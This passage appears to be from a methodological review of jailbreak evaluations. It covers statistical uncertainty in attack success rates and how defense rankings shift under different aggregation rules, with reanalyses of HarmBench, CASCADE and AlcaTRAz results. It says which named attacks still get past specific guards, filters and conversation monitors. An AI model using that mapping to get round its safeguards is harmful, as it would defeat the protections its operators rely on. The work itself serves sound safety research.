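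At a temperature of zero, the label still changed between seeds for 5 to 12 percent of requests. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer with all five seeds for only 17.6 percent of requests. The other answers probably varied because of tiny rounding differences in the computation. The judge was also inconsistent, giving different labels to identical answers on at least nine of the 81 requests where Qwen's label changed at temperature zero.

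Many such changes cancel out in an average. In the invented example, 20 unstable requests out of 100 moved the total by only about 4 points.

*The Great Pretender* reran the attacks themselves with five seeds. The success rate varied by at most 20 percentage points in most configurations and by 50 in one. The paper attributes the 50-point spread partly to its test set of ten prompts, where a single changed outcome moves the rate by 10 points. If outcomes are independent between prompts, a 20-point spread on ten prompts would shrink to about 6 points on 100. The order of the attacks stayed the same across seeds, and the paper concludes that researchers needn't report the seed when they only compare attacks. Ten prompts are too few to support that advice for attacks with similar success rates.

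The judge's temperature had a larger effect. When a prompt had to pass ten evaluations in a row, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the measured success rate of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, from 86 to 32 percent. Slight inconsistency in the judge can cause a drop this large, because a response with a 90 percent chance of passing each evaluation has only a 35 percent chance of passing all ten.

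Best-of-K results can be unstable when single attempts rarely succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* repeated its experiment on four models. The share of requests with at least one success changed by no more than 2 percentage points on three models, but fell from 15 to 8 percent on a Gemma model, where single attempts succeeded least often.

Other evaluations have similar problems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran ordinary agent benchmarks ten times per configuration and concluded that a 3-point improvement in a single run could be pure chance.

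The choice of requests can change an attack's success rate far more than randomness in the computation does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that for JailbreakBench, randomness from querying some models through an outside service changes success rates by at most 1 to 3 points. But PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 58 percent of the requests original to that benchmark and 83 percent of those taken from AdvBench, an older collection. GCG succeeded on 80 and 83 percent, respectively, so the effect of the requests also depends on the attack.

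### Intervals for one rate and for a difference

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would contain the true rate in 95 percent of repeated tests. For a measured rate a on n independent requests, the usual approximation is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n).

An attack success rate of 20 percent on 100 requests has a standard error of 4 points and a 95 percent interval of about ±8 points. For the difference between two independent tests of this kind, the margin is √2 times larger, about ±11 points, because the variances add. Two defenses that score 20 and 30 percent could therefore be equally good.

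Halving the margin of error takes four times as many requests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common safety datasets contain 100 to 500 requests and that papers often use subsets, some as small as 40. With 50 requests per test, the margin of error for the difference between two attack success rates near 20 percent is about ±16 percentage points.

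The normal approximation fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives an interval of ±0. It is better to calculate how high the true success rate could be before zero successes became unlikely. If the true rate is a, the chance of no successes in 100 requests is (1 − a)^100, which is 5 percent when a is about 3 percent. A defense that blocks all 100 requests could still fail on about 3 percent of similar requests.

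Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation on simulated data. With 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and coverage was lower with smaller samples. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which still works when the rate is near zero. For 20 successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 13.3 to 28.9 percent, close to the interval from the normal approximation. For zero successes in 100, it runs from 0 to 3.7 percent.

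### Ten attacks on the same 100 requests

Ten attacks on 100 requests produce 1,000 outcomes, but these aren't 1,000 independent trials. A request that one attack can't break is often hard for the others too. If m attacks share each request, and outcomes on the same request have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean grows by a factor that statisticians call the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

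With ten attacks and a correlation of 0.3, the variance inflation factor is 3.7, so the 1,000 outcomes give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. At a mean ASR of 20 percent, the margin of error is ±4.8 points, compared with ±2.5 for 1,000 independent trials.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports tests of six defenses on six models. The tests produced 13,800 records, but from only 100 jailbreak prompts. One defense, a filter for statistically unusual text, detected nothing in 3,000 records. If those records had come from 3,000 independent prompts, the filter's true detection rate would probably be below 0.1 percent. Because there were only 100 different prompts, the rate on new prompts could be as high as about 3 percent.

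Results from repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent either. *The Great Pretender* calculates its intervals as if 1,000 prompts with five seeds each were 5,000 independent trials. If all five runs of a prompt usually agree, those intervals are too narrow by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2.

One remedy is to resample by request, a form of the *bootstrap*. A program draws 100 requests at random from the original 100, with repetition allowed. It keeps all ten outcomes of each request together, which preserves the correlation between attacks, and recalculates the mean ASR. It repeats the draw and the calculation thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95 percent of results.

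This method works poorly when successes are rare, because resampling can't turn a request with no recorded success into a broken one. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested its own version, which also redraws the attempts, on simulated data with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt. The true best-of-100 ASR was 63.4 percent, but the interval contained it in only 4 percent of the simulated datasets. The lower end of the interval never exceeded the true value, so it was still a valid lower bound.

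### Paired comparisons

When two defenses face the same requests, researchers can compare them request by request. Suppose attacks break 20 of 100 requests under defense A and 30 under defense B. If the tests were independent, the difference would be 10 ± 12 points, which is compatible with no difference. But if 15 requests break under both defenses, 5 only under A and 15 only under B, the paired difference is 10 ± 8.5 points, which is evidence that A is better. Pairing narrows the uncertainty by removing variation in difficulty that affects both defenses equally. With several attacks, researchers first average each request's difference over the attacks, which leaves 100 numbers to analyze.

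A case study by Beyer and colleagues shows why the results for individual requests are needed. They checked a published claim that OpenAI's o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than earlier models. They estimated from a chart that o1 responded correctly to 232 of 250 harmless requests from a public dataset, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 222. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 12 percent of the time (p = 0.12), so the result is inconclusive by the usual 5 percent standard.

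But that test treats the models' results as independent, although both models answered the same requests. If o1 got everything right that Claude did, plus ten more, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.002. If the two models never failed on the same request, the p-value would be about 0.18. The published totals are consistent with both cases. Beyer and colleagues add that the original study's overall conclusion is still sound because the study also used larger private datasets.

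### Intervals for ranks

A ranking puts some defense first even when all the defenses are equally good. Suppose two defenses have true attack success rates of 15 and 20 percent, and each is tested on its own 100 requests. The worse defense would rank higher in about 15 percent of such tests, and another 5 percent would end in a tie.

A rank can have an interval too, and one way to get it is to count the rivals that are clearly better and clearly worse. If a defense has nine rivals, of which two are clearly better and three clearly worse, its rank is between third and seventh. Another option is to resample the requests and rank the defenses each time, but this tends to give intervals that are too narrow when defenses are nearly tied.

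A claim that one defense is clearly better than another has to account for the number of comparisons. Ten defenses form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, tests at the 5 percent level would still produce about two false differences on average. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent by 45, which widens a margin of ±11 points to about ±18.

These calculations can also support a ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, with the Qwen3 judge, Llama 2's mean ASR was 13 points below Qwen3-8B's, which was 24 points below Vicuna's. The researchers tested only 50 requests per model and don't claim that any difference is statistically significant. Even if the attacks succeeded on the same requests as often as the published rates allow, the margins of error on these differences would be about ±9 and ±12 points, treating the models' results as independent. The order of the three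 models is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of requests. The order of the attacks is less certain, since DeepInception ranks ahead of AutoDAN by 56 successes to 55.

### The attacks tested and attacks in general

All the intervals so far treat the list of attacks as fixed. They support a claim such as "these ten attacks succeed on 20 percent of requests like these, give or take 5 points." A claim about jailbreaks in general also has to account for which attacks the researchers happened to include, which requires resampling attack families as well as requests.

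Evaluations usually include too few jailbreak families to give a precise estimate of the average success rate across a larger population of families. Suppose four families have success rates of 5, 10, 20 and 45 percent. Their mean is 20 percent, but if they were a random sample from that population, the standard 95 percent interval for its mean would be about ±28 points. Testing more requests in each family would hardly narrow the interval. Comparisons between defenses have the same problem. If defense A beats defense B in all four families, a test that counts only the direction of each difference gives a p-value of 0.125. Defense A would have to win in every one of at least six families to bring the p-value below 0.05.

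*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a similar effect in mathematics and programming tests. The standard deviation of scores between draws was 2.7 points when 100 math problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. For the same reason, ten variants of GCG probably provide little information about attacks in general.

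Resampling whole sources didn't solve the problem, because the resulting 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 85 percent of the time with ten math templates, 53 percent with two code repositories and never with one. Qiu proposes estimating the variation between sources from earlier evaluations. On the programming benchmark, results from ten earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new system to within 3 percent, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

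Jailbreak researchers could try this if more papers published results by family. But it would be less reliable than for programming tasks, because people design new attacks to beat existing defenses. Past variation between families would probably understate how much a new family can change the result.

### Why the highest observed rate is too high

Random error tends to inflate strongest-attack ASR but not the mean. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 10 percent, and researchers test each one independently on 50 requests. Lucky and unlucky results cancel out in the mean, which is still expected to be 10 percent. The highest of the ten measured rates is expected to be about 17 percent, because it comes from whichever attack was luckiest.

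The bias grows with the number of attacks and shrinks with the number of requests. The expected maximum is 13.6 percent with three attacks and about 12 percent with ten attacks on 500 requests each. The bias is smaller if all the attacks use the same requests and tend to succeed on the same ones.

The same bias affects papers that report only an attack's best setting, a practice that *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* criticizes. Suppose an attack has 36 equally good settings, each with a true success rate of 3 percent. If researchers test each setting independently on 100 requests, the highest measured rate is expected to be about 7 percent by luck.

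The remedy is to use one set of requests to choose the strongest attack and another to measure its success rate. In the example with ten equal attacks, the chosen attack's expected rate on new requests is 10 percent. This method also fits the attacker that strongest-attack ASR describes, who must choose an attack before using it on new requests. Researchers should choose separately for each defense, since the strongest attack may differ.

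Splitting the requests leaves fewer for the final measurement, but researchers can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. With a small selection set, they may also pick an attack that isn't the strongest. The result then somewhat underestimates the best attack's true rate, although it is still a fair estimate of the success rate for an attacker who tested on the same number of requests.

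### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). That figure covers benchmarks of all kinds and doesn't count repeated runs, so the share for jailbreak papers could be higher or lower. Beyer and colleagues say that safety evaluations rarely include uncertainty, but give no percentage.

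Some papers explain why they omit error bars. *MetaDefense* (2025), which proposes a defense against jailbreaks that use fine-tuning, did not repeat its experiments because of the cost and because its improvements were large. It calls this practice "standard in the LLM community." *VERA* (2025), which introduces an attack, also cites the cost of running multiple seeds and adds that many well-known jailbreak papers have no error bars either.

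Large improvements are less likely to be noise. A drop from 60 to 10 percent on 100 requests is far outside the margin of error. The compute required is also an obstacle to rerunning some attacks, since GCG with default settings needs 256,000 passes through the model for each request, according to Beyer and colleagues. But judging stored responses again takes little compute. An interval that accounts for the choice of requests needs no new responses, and anyone with the outcome for each request and attack can calculate it in seconds.

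## Published defense comparisons ranked by different rules

Several papers publish a success rate for every combination of defense and attack, so anyone can rank the same defenses by different rules. Unless the text says otherwise, the rankings in this section are recalculated from those rates rather than taken from the papers. They use the mean success rate with equal weight per attack method, the mean with equal weight per family, the success rate of the strongest attack, and the mean with one family left out.

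Calculating union ASR requires the outcome for each request, which these tables don't contain. For a strong defense, though, the largest rate and the sum of the rates can give close lower and upper bounds on it.

### R2D2 in HarmBench

HarmBench's results are dated, but they include an unusually clear reversal. To make R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model while attacking it with GCG. They kept a pool of 180 GCG prompts and repeatedly updated samples from it against the current version of the model. The training made the model less likely to produce the compliant opening that GCG aims for and more likely to produce a fixed refusal.

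R2D2 resisted GCG very well. The attack succeeded on 5.9 percent of requests to R2D2, compared with 31.8 percent for Llama 2 7B and 30.2 percent for Llama 2 13B. Mazeika and colleagues ranked R2D2 third by average ASR over all attacks, behind those two models. But Llama 2 70B also has a lower average in their full results, so R2D2 is fourth among the 19 open-weight models with a result for every attack.

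The next table covers 15 attacks, excluding the direct request, and uses the four families described earlier. Zephyr 7B shares R2D2's base model but not its training against GCG. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Equal methods | Equal families | Strongest attack | Without language-model optimizers | Without token optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 5.7 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
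| Llama 2 13B | 8.8 | 6.1 | 30.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 10.9 | 7.7 | 37.5 | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| R2D2 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 60.8 | 7.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 35.4 | 32.7 | 59.2 | 32.2 | 36.9 |
| Koala 7B | 47.5 | 41.3 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 43.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 62.1 | 61.6 | 75.0 | 61.5 | 61.3 |

R2D2's attack success rates add up to 19.0 for the seven token-optimization methods, 213.8 for the five language-model optimizers, and 41.3 for the two methods that use custom templates or pipelines. Human-written jailbreaks succeed 13.6 percent of the time. The mean over methods is 287.7 / 15, or 19.2 percent. The mean over families is (2.71 + 42.76 + 20.65 + 13.60) / 4, or 19.9 percent, and R2D2 ranks fourth by either mean.

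R2D2 drops to sixth when models are ranked by the strongest attack against each, because TAP succeeds against it on 60.8 percent of requests. Koala 7B, an early chat model, has a mean attack success rate two and a half times as high as R2D2's, but the strongest attack against it succeeds no more often than TAP does against R2D2. With 400 requests, the margin of error for a difference between two such rates is about ±7 points, so R2D2 could rank anywhere from fourth to twelfth by this rule, though it is clearly behind all three Llama 2 models.

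When every attack method has equal weight, leaving out the language-model optimizers moves R2D2 to first place, although its lead of 1.1 points over Llama 2 13B is probably within sampling error. R2D2 rises because seven of the ten remaining methods use token optimization, the family it was trained against. If the three remaining families have equal weight instead, R2D2 stays fourth, with an attack success rate of 12.3 percent, compared with 5.0 to 6.7 percent for the Llama 2 models.

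A comparison with Zephyr shows where the training helped.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 30% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

In PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot, a language model writes new prompts based on earlier ones. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the small gains on these attacks to how little they resemble GCG, and suggest training against several different attacks. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, though, because R2D2 also resists human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN fairly well, and neither looks like GCG's strings.

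The gap is even wider on the 200 ordinary requests, which have no added context and don't ask for copyrighted text. GCG succeeded on none of them against R2D2, while TAP succeeded on 76.5 percent.

R2D2's rank also changes when the comparison includes closed models, because only seven of the 15 attacks have results for all the closed models. On those seven, R2D2 averages 29.7 percent and ranks eleventh of 29 models, nearly level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 29.5 percent. This comparison excludes six of the seven token-optimization methods, which removes most of R2D2's advantage.

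The order of the three Llama 2 models is less informative. The 7B and 13B models swap places between the two means, but they differ by less than half a point on each mean and by 2.5 points on the strongest attack, all within sampling error.

### Guards and combinations in CASCADE

In a more recent study, from September 2026, Luo and Han picked five of 19 attacks and screened 15 defenses for their effect on ordinary answers. They then ran the five attacks against the remaining 11 defenses, alone and in combination, with 100 requests each on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Two of the attacks, Adaptive and DSN, use text optimized on another model. Refusal Suppression and SequentialBreak are templates, and SequentialBreak disguises the request. ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite the request.

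The next table compares six guard models. Each figure is an average across Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The strongest-attack figure averages the highest attack success rate on each model. Without any defense, the five attacks have an average success rate of 95.9 percent.

| Guard | Equal methods | Equal families | Strongest attack | Without templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, on prompts | 19.1% | 26.9% | 66.0% | 23.0% |
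| WildGuard, on answers | 28.3% | 29.7% | 62.5% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, on prompts | 28.5% | 34.3% | 63.0% | 32.7% |
| GuardReasoner, on answers | 31.9% | 33.0% | 91.5% | 21.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, on answers | 32.1% | 33.4% | 97.0% | 20.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, on prompts | 43.7% | 52.3% | 95.0% | 53.5% |

Llama Guard 3's rank changes the most: it is fifth by the mean over methods, last by strongest attack and first without templates. SequentialBreak accounts for all of the change, since it succeeds on 97 percent of requests while the other four attacks average 15.9 percent. In the last column, Llama Guard's lead over GuardReasoner and WildGuard is within sampling error, but it leads gpt-oss-safeguard by almost 13 points, which is outside sampling error.

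WildGuard has the lowest mean attack success rate when it screens prompts, but ReNeLLM still succeeds against it on 66 percent of requests. WildGuard falls to third when defenses are ranked by the strongest attack against each, although the top three are too close to separate. Prompt Guard 2 blocks Adaptive and Refusal Suppression completely, but it stays near the bottom under every rule because ReNeLLM succeeds on 95 percent of requests and DSN on 65.5 percent.

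Two of Luo and Han's defense combinations both score 86.7 percent on their own measure, the average percentage reduction in ASR. One screens prompts with Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, and the other screens answers with Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner. The two are very different defenses, as their remaining success rates show.

| Attack | Prompt guards | Answer guards |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0% | 2% |
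| DSN | 3% | 7% |
| Refusal Suppression | 0% | 1.5% |
| SequentialBreak | 9.5% | 52% |
| ReNeLLM | 50% | 3% |
| Equal methods | 12.5% | 13.1% |
| Equal families | 18.8% | 11.4% |
| Strongest attack (average over models) | 50% | 52% |
| Without ReNeLLM | 3.1% | 15.6% |
| Without SequentialBreak | 13.3% | 3.4% |

The two are practically tied when ranked by the mean over methods or by the strongest attack. Weighting each family equally puts the answer guards ahead by more than 7 points, because ReNeLLM is the only method in its family and so its weight rises from one fifth to one third. Leaving out ReNeLLM or SequentialBreak gives one side or the other a lead of about 10 points or more. These gaps are too large to be sampling error.

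The rates for each attack also show that the two combinations have complementary weaknesses. When Luo and Han used both and added a short safety reminder to the prompt, no attack succeeded on more than 7 percent of requests. Someone who saw only the combinations' identical scores of 86.7 percent would have had no reason to expect this.

Luo and Han then tested their three recommended defenses on newer models with 200 HarmBench requests. On GPT-5.4-mini, the combination they recommend for utility reduced ASR by 92.3 percent on average, and the pair of prompt guards reduced it by 90.4 percent. These averages differ by only 1.9 percentage points, but the strongest attack succeeded on 1.0 percent of requests with the first defense and 21.5 percent with the second.

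The average hides this because it weights the percentage reduction for each attack equally, even for an attack that rarely works. DSN succeeded on only four of the 200 requests without a defense and on one with the utility combination. That one success makes the reduction 75 percent instead of 100, which lowers the combination's overall score by 5 points. ReNeLLM succeeded 43 times against the prompt guards, but this lowers the guards' score by only about 8 points.

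Here the published rates nearly determine union ASR. For the utility combination, the only rates above zero are 0.5 and 1.0 percent, so union ASR is between 1.0 and 1.5 percent. For the prompt guards, it is between 21.5 and 22.0 percent. The combination that Luo and Han recommend for high security has a union ASR of zero because no attack succeeded. The test used 200 requests, so the combination's true rate against these attacks could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

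The high-security combination did less well on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Four attacks never succeeded, but SequentialBreak succeeded on 16.5 percent of requests. The average reduction of more than 96 percent largely hides this weakness.

Luo and Han chose their five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, which they acknowledge may miss attacks suited to a particular defense. Their perplexity filter, which blocks statistically unusual text, cut the DSN attack's success rate from 93.5 to 1.5 percent but didn't reduce any of the other four rates. In a test made up mostly of attacks like DSN, the filter would have looked like one of the best defenses.

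### An audit with fluent prompts

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues audited defenses of this kind with semantic attacks. These are fluent prompts, such as role-play scenarios, with no odd string for a defense to detect or remove. The developers of most of these defenses had tested them on token optimization and other automated attacks. SmoothLLM, for example, makes random character changes to copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. Its developers reported that this reduced GCG's success rate to below 1 percent.

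Pratap and colleagues tested five defenses against the same 100 prompts on six open-weight models. They don't give separate rates for each type of prompt, so the recalculation applies the ranking rules across models instead of across attacks. A company that hasn't yet chosen a model might care about the mean across models, but one that already uses the weakest model needs the rate for that model.

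| Defense | Mean of six models | Highest rate on any model | Mean without Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 56.0% | 4.8% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.7% | 36.0% | 7.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 52.0% | 3.4% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% | 43.0% | 7.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 49.0% | 8.4% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.0% | 62.5% | 6.7% |

SmoothLLM does worse than no defense when ranked by mean attack success rate, but better when ranked by the highest rate. Self-Denoised Smoothing, which masks some of the words and has the model fill them in, ranks first by both measures. Almost all of its advantage comes from IBM's Granite 4.1, where it cuts the success rate from 56 to 28 percent. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate rises from 24 to 36 percent. Without Granite, Self-Denoised Smoothing does worse than no defense, and Semantic Smoothing, which paraphrases the prompt, moves from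 last to second among the five defenses.

Most of these changes are too small to interpret. Even if the six models' results are independent, the margin of error for a difference between two means is about ±3 points, and no defense differs from the undefended mean by that much. The evidence is much stronger for Granite with Self-Denoised Smoothing (p < 0.001). The rates exclude the 43 of this defense's 600 runs that had errors.

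Pratap and colleagues conclude that defenses sometimes make models less safe, because 11 of the 30 combinations of defense and model had a higher attack success rate than the undefended model. Their clearest case is SmoothLLM on Phi-4, where the rate rose from 24 to 38 percent (p ≈ 0.03). But with 30 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two results this extreme.

Five of the 11 increases also come from Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter. Both are designed to block prompts, so they shouldn't make a model more likely to comply with the prompts they let through. Yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0 to 11 percent with Erase-and-Check, and Gemma's from 0 to 5 percent with the perplexity filter. These increases more likely come from random variation between runs or from how the audit implemented the defenses. If either can move one model's rate by 5 or 11 points, a 2-point difference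 between means is weak evidence of which defense is better.

The audit gives stronger evidence about the models than about how the defenses rank. Granite and Phi-4 had the two highest rates under every condition in the table, and the other four models never exceeded 11 percent. For these prompts, choosing a different model would have helped more than adding any of the defenses.

That conclusion didn't hold for multi-turn attacks. Pratap and colleagues tested a sixth defense, a monitor that checks the conversation after each turn, against attacks that spread a request over four turns. DeepSeek had refused every single-turn prompt without a defense, but it was the weakest model in this test, with an attack success rate of 75.7 percent. The average across the six models was 42.1 percent.

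The results table lists this average as 28.8 points above the undefended baseline, but that baseline comes from single-turn prompts. The difference therefore doesn't measure the monitor's effect, and Pratap and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute rates. The monitor's failure to raise an alarm in 88 percent of the successful jailbreaks is better evidence of its weakness.

### AlcaTRAz and the severity of answers

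The ranking rules so far count every successful attack equally. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) instead scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or an unrelated answer, to 10, for full compliance. Their defense inserts punctuation at selected points in the prompt to disrupt jailbreaks. They learned where to insert it using genetic programming, which combines and mutates candidate rules over many generations.

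The comparison tested AlcaTRAz and three other defenses on 33 open-weight models, using 22 attacks and the unchanged requests. Answers to 1,120 harmless questions were scored on the same scale, and for these answers a high score is good. The last column is recalculated from the overall averages using the comparison's formula, which adds the reduction in the harmful score to the change in the harmless score.

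| Defense | Mean score, harmful | Harmful answers scoring 8–10 | Mean score, harmless | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 | 0 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 | 1.90 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 | 0.79 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 | −2.25 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 | −2.17 |

RA-LLM, which randomly drops parts of the prompt, and Goal Prioritization, which tells the model to put safety first, both lower the mean score. But both produce a larger share of severe answers than undefended models do. An evaluator who counted scores of 8 or more as successful attacks would rank both defenses below no defense.

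The two results are compatible because models with these defenses give far fewer answers in the middle of the scale. The share of answers scoring from 3 to 7 falls from 44 percent without a defense to 7 percent with RA-LLM, while refusals and near-refusals rise from 6 to 40 percent. The increase in severe answers is small, and Reš and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. It is safer to conclude that RA-LLM doesn't noticeably reduce severe answers than that it causes more of them.

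*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a similar conflict for an AI agent. Spotlighting, one of the prompt-injection defenses that Nasr and colleagues re-tested, lowered the ASR from 48 to 40 percent, but episodes in the two most severe categories rose from one to three. This is a good reason to report severity, though a rise that small could easily be chance.

AlcaTRAz does better than RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization on both harmful and harmless prompts, so it ranks above them however the two averages are weighted. Reš and colleagues weight safety and usefulness equally, which puts AlcaTRAz ahead of Llama Guard, but Llama Guard would rank higher if safety had more than about 70 percent of the weight.

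Llama Guard blocked so many harmless questions that a system refusing everything would have had a slightly better combined score, −1.97. Reš and colleagues say their thresholds and implementation may be the cause, so this result also needs caution. In Luo and Han's tests, Llama Guard 3 lowered their measure of answer quality by only 4.1 percent.

In its headline result, AlcaTRAz had the best combined score in 73.4 percent of the 726 combinations of model and attack, and RA-LLM had the best in 23.5 percent. Counting wins this way gives a narrow win on a weak attack the same weight as a large win on a dangerous one. The count also doesn't show how many attacks still work, because it only compares AlcaTRAz with the other defenses.

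The randomsearch attack, which optimizes a suffix by trial and error, still works. Its median score fell only from 10 to 8, so at least half of the answers scored 8 or more. If scores of 8 or more count as success, strongest-attack ASR is at least 50 percent, nearly twice the average of 26.9 percent.

Reš and colleagues write that aggregate rates "conflate defense quality with benchmark composition." Before any defense was applied, the median score was already 4 or lower for both unchanged and translated requests, but 10 for randomsearch. They present the results for each attack as charts of score distributions, so a mean over families can't be calculated from printed rates.

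They also tested only fixed attacks and do not claim protection against an attacker who knows the rule. Circuit Breakers failed on every HarmBench request under adaptive attack, which is a reason to take this limit seriously. An attacker who reran randomsearch with AlcaTRAz in place could probably do better than the fixed prompts did.

### Which defenses change places

The defenses that change rank are the ones with uneven protection. R2D2, Llama Guard 3 and the prompt guards each block some attacks almost completely but let others through about half the time or more. Ranking by strongest attack usually moves such a defense down, and leaving out the attack family it blocks least well moves it up. Averaging over families instead of methods has a less predictable effect. It left R2D2 in fourth place but separated two of Luo and Han's combinations that had been practically tied.

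The ranking of two defenses can change with the weights given to just two attacks. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei et al., 2025) tested defenses on Vicuna with 50 requests. AutoDAN succeeded 90 percent of the time against a defense that adds examples of refusals to the prompt, and 46 percent against one that paraphrases the prompt. Cipher, which encodes the request, succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against the refusal examples and 27.1 percent against paraphrasing. In a weighted average of these two attacks, paraphrasing is the better defense whenever AutoDAN has more than 36 percent of the weight.

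The safeguards that developers build into their models follow the same pattern. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) tested nine closed models with 15 attacks and 342 requests.

| Model | Mean | Strongest attack | Strongest attack without Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 40% | 27% |
| OpenAI o1 | 21% | 73% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 61% | 61% |

o1 is safer than GPT-5 by the mean and less safe by strongest attack, and the 12-point gap in the second ranking is larger than its margin of error of about ±7. Without an attack called Morpheus, o1 is ahead by both rules. Strongest-attack ASR can therefore depend on whether the test includes one particular method. That is appropriate if attackers can use the method, but it makes the ranking sensitive to omissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes first in all three columns.

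Rankings are more stable when one defense is better across most attacks. For example, the Llama 2 models in HarmBench stay well ahead of Koala and Zephyr under every rule. Uniformly weak models also tend to keep their rank. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models. Every attack succeeded at least 50 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that model's average is at least 50 percent however the attacks are weighted.
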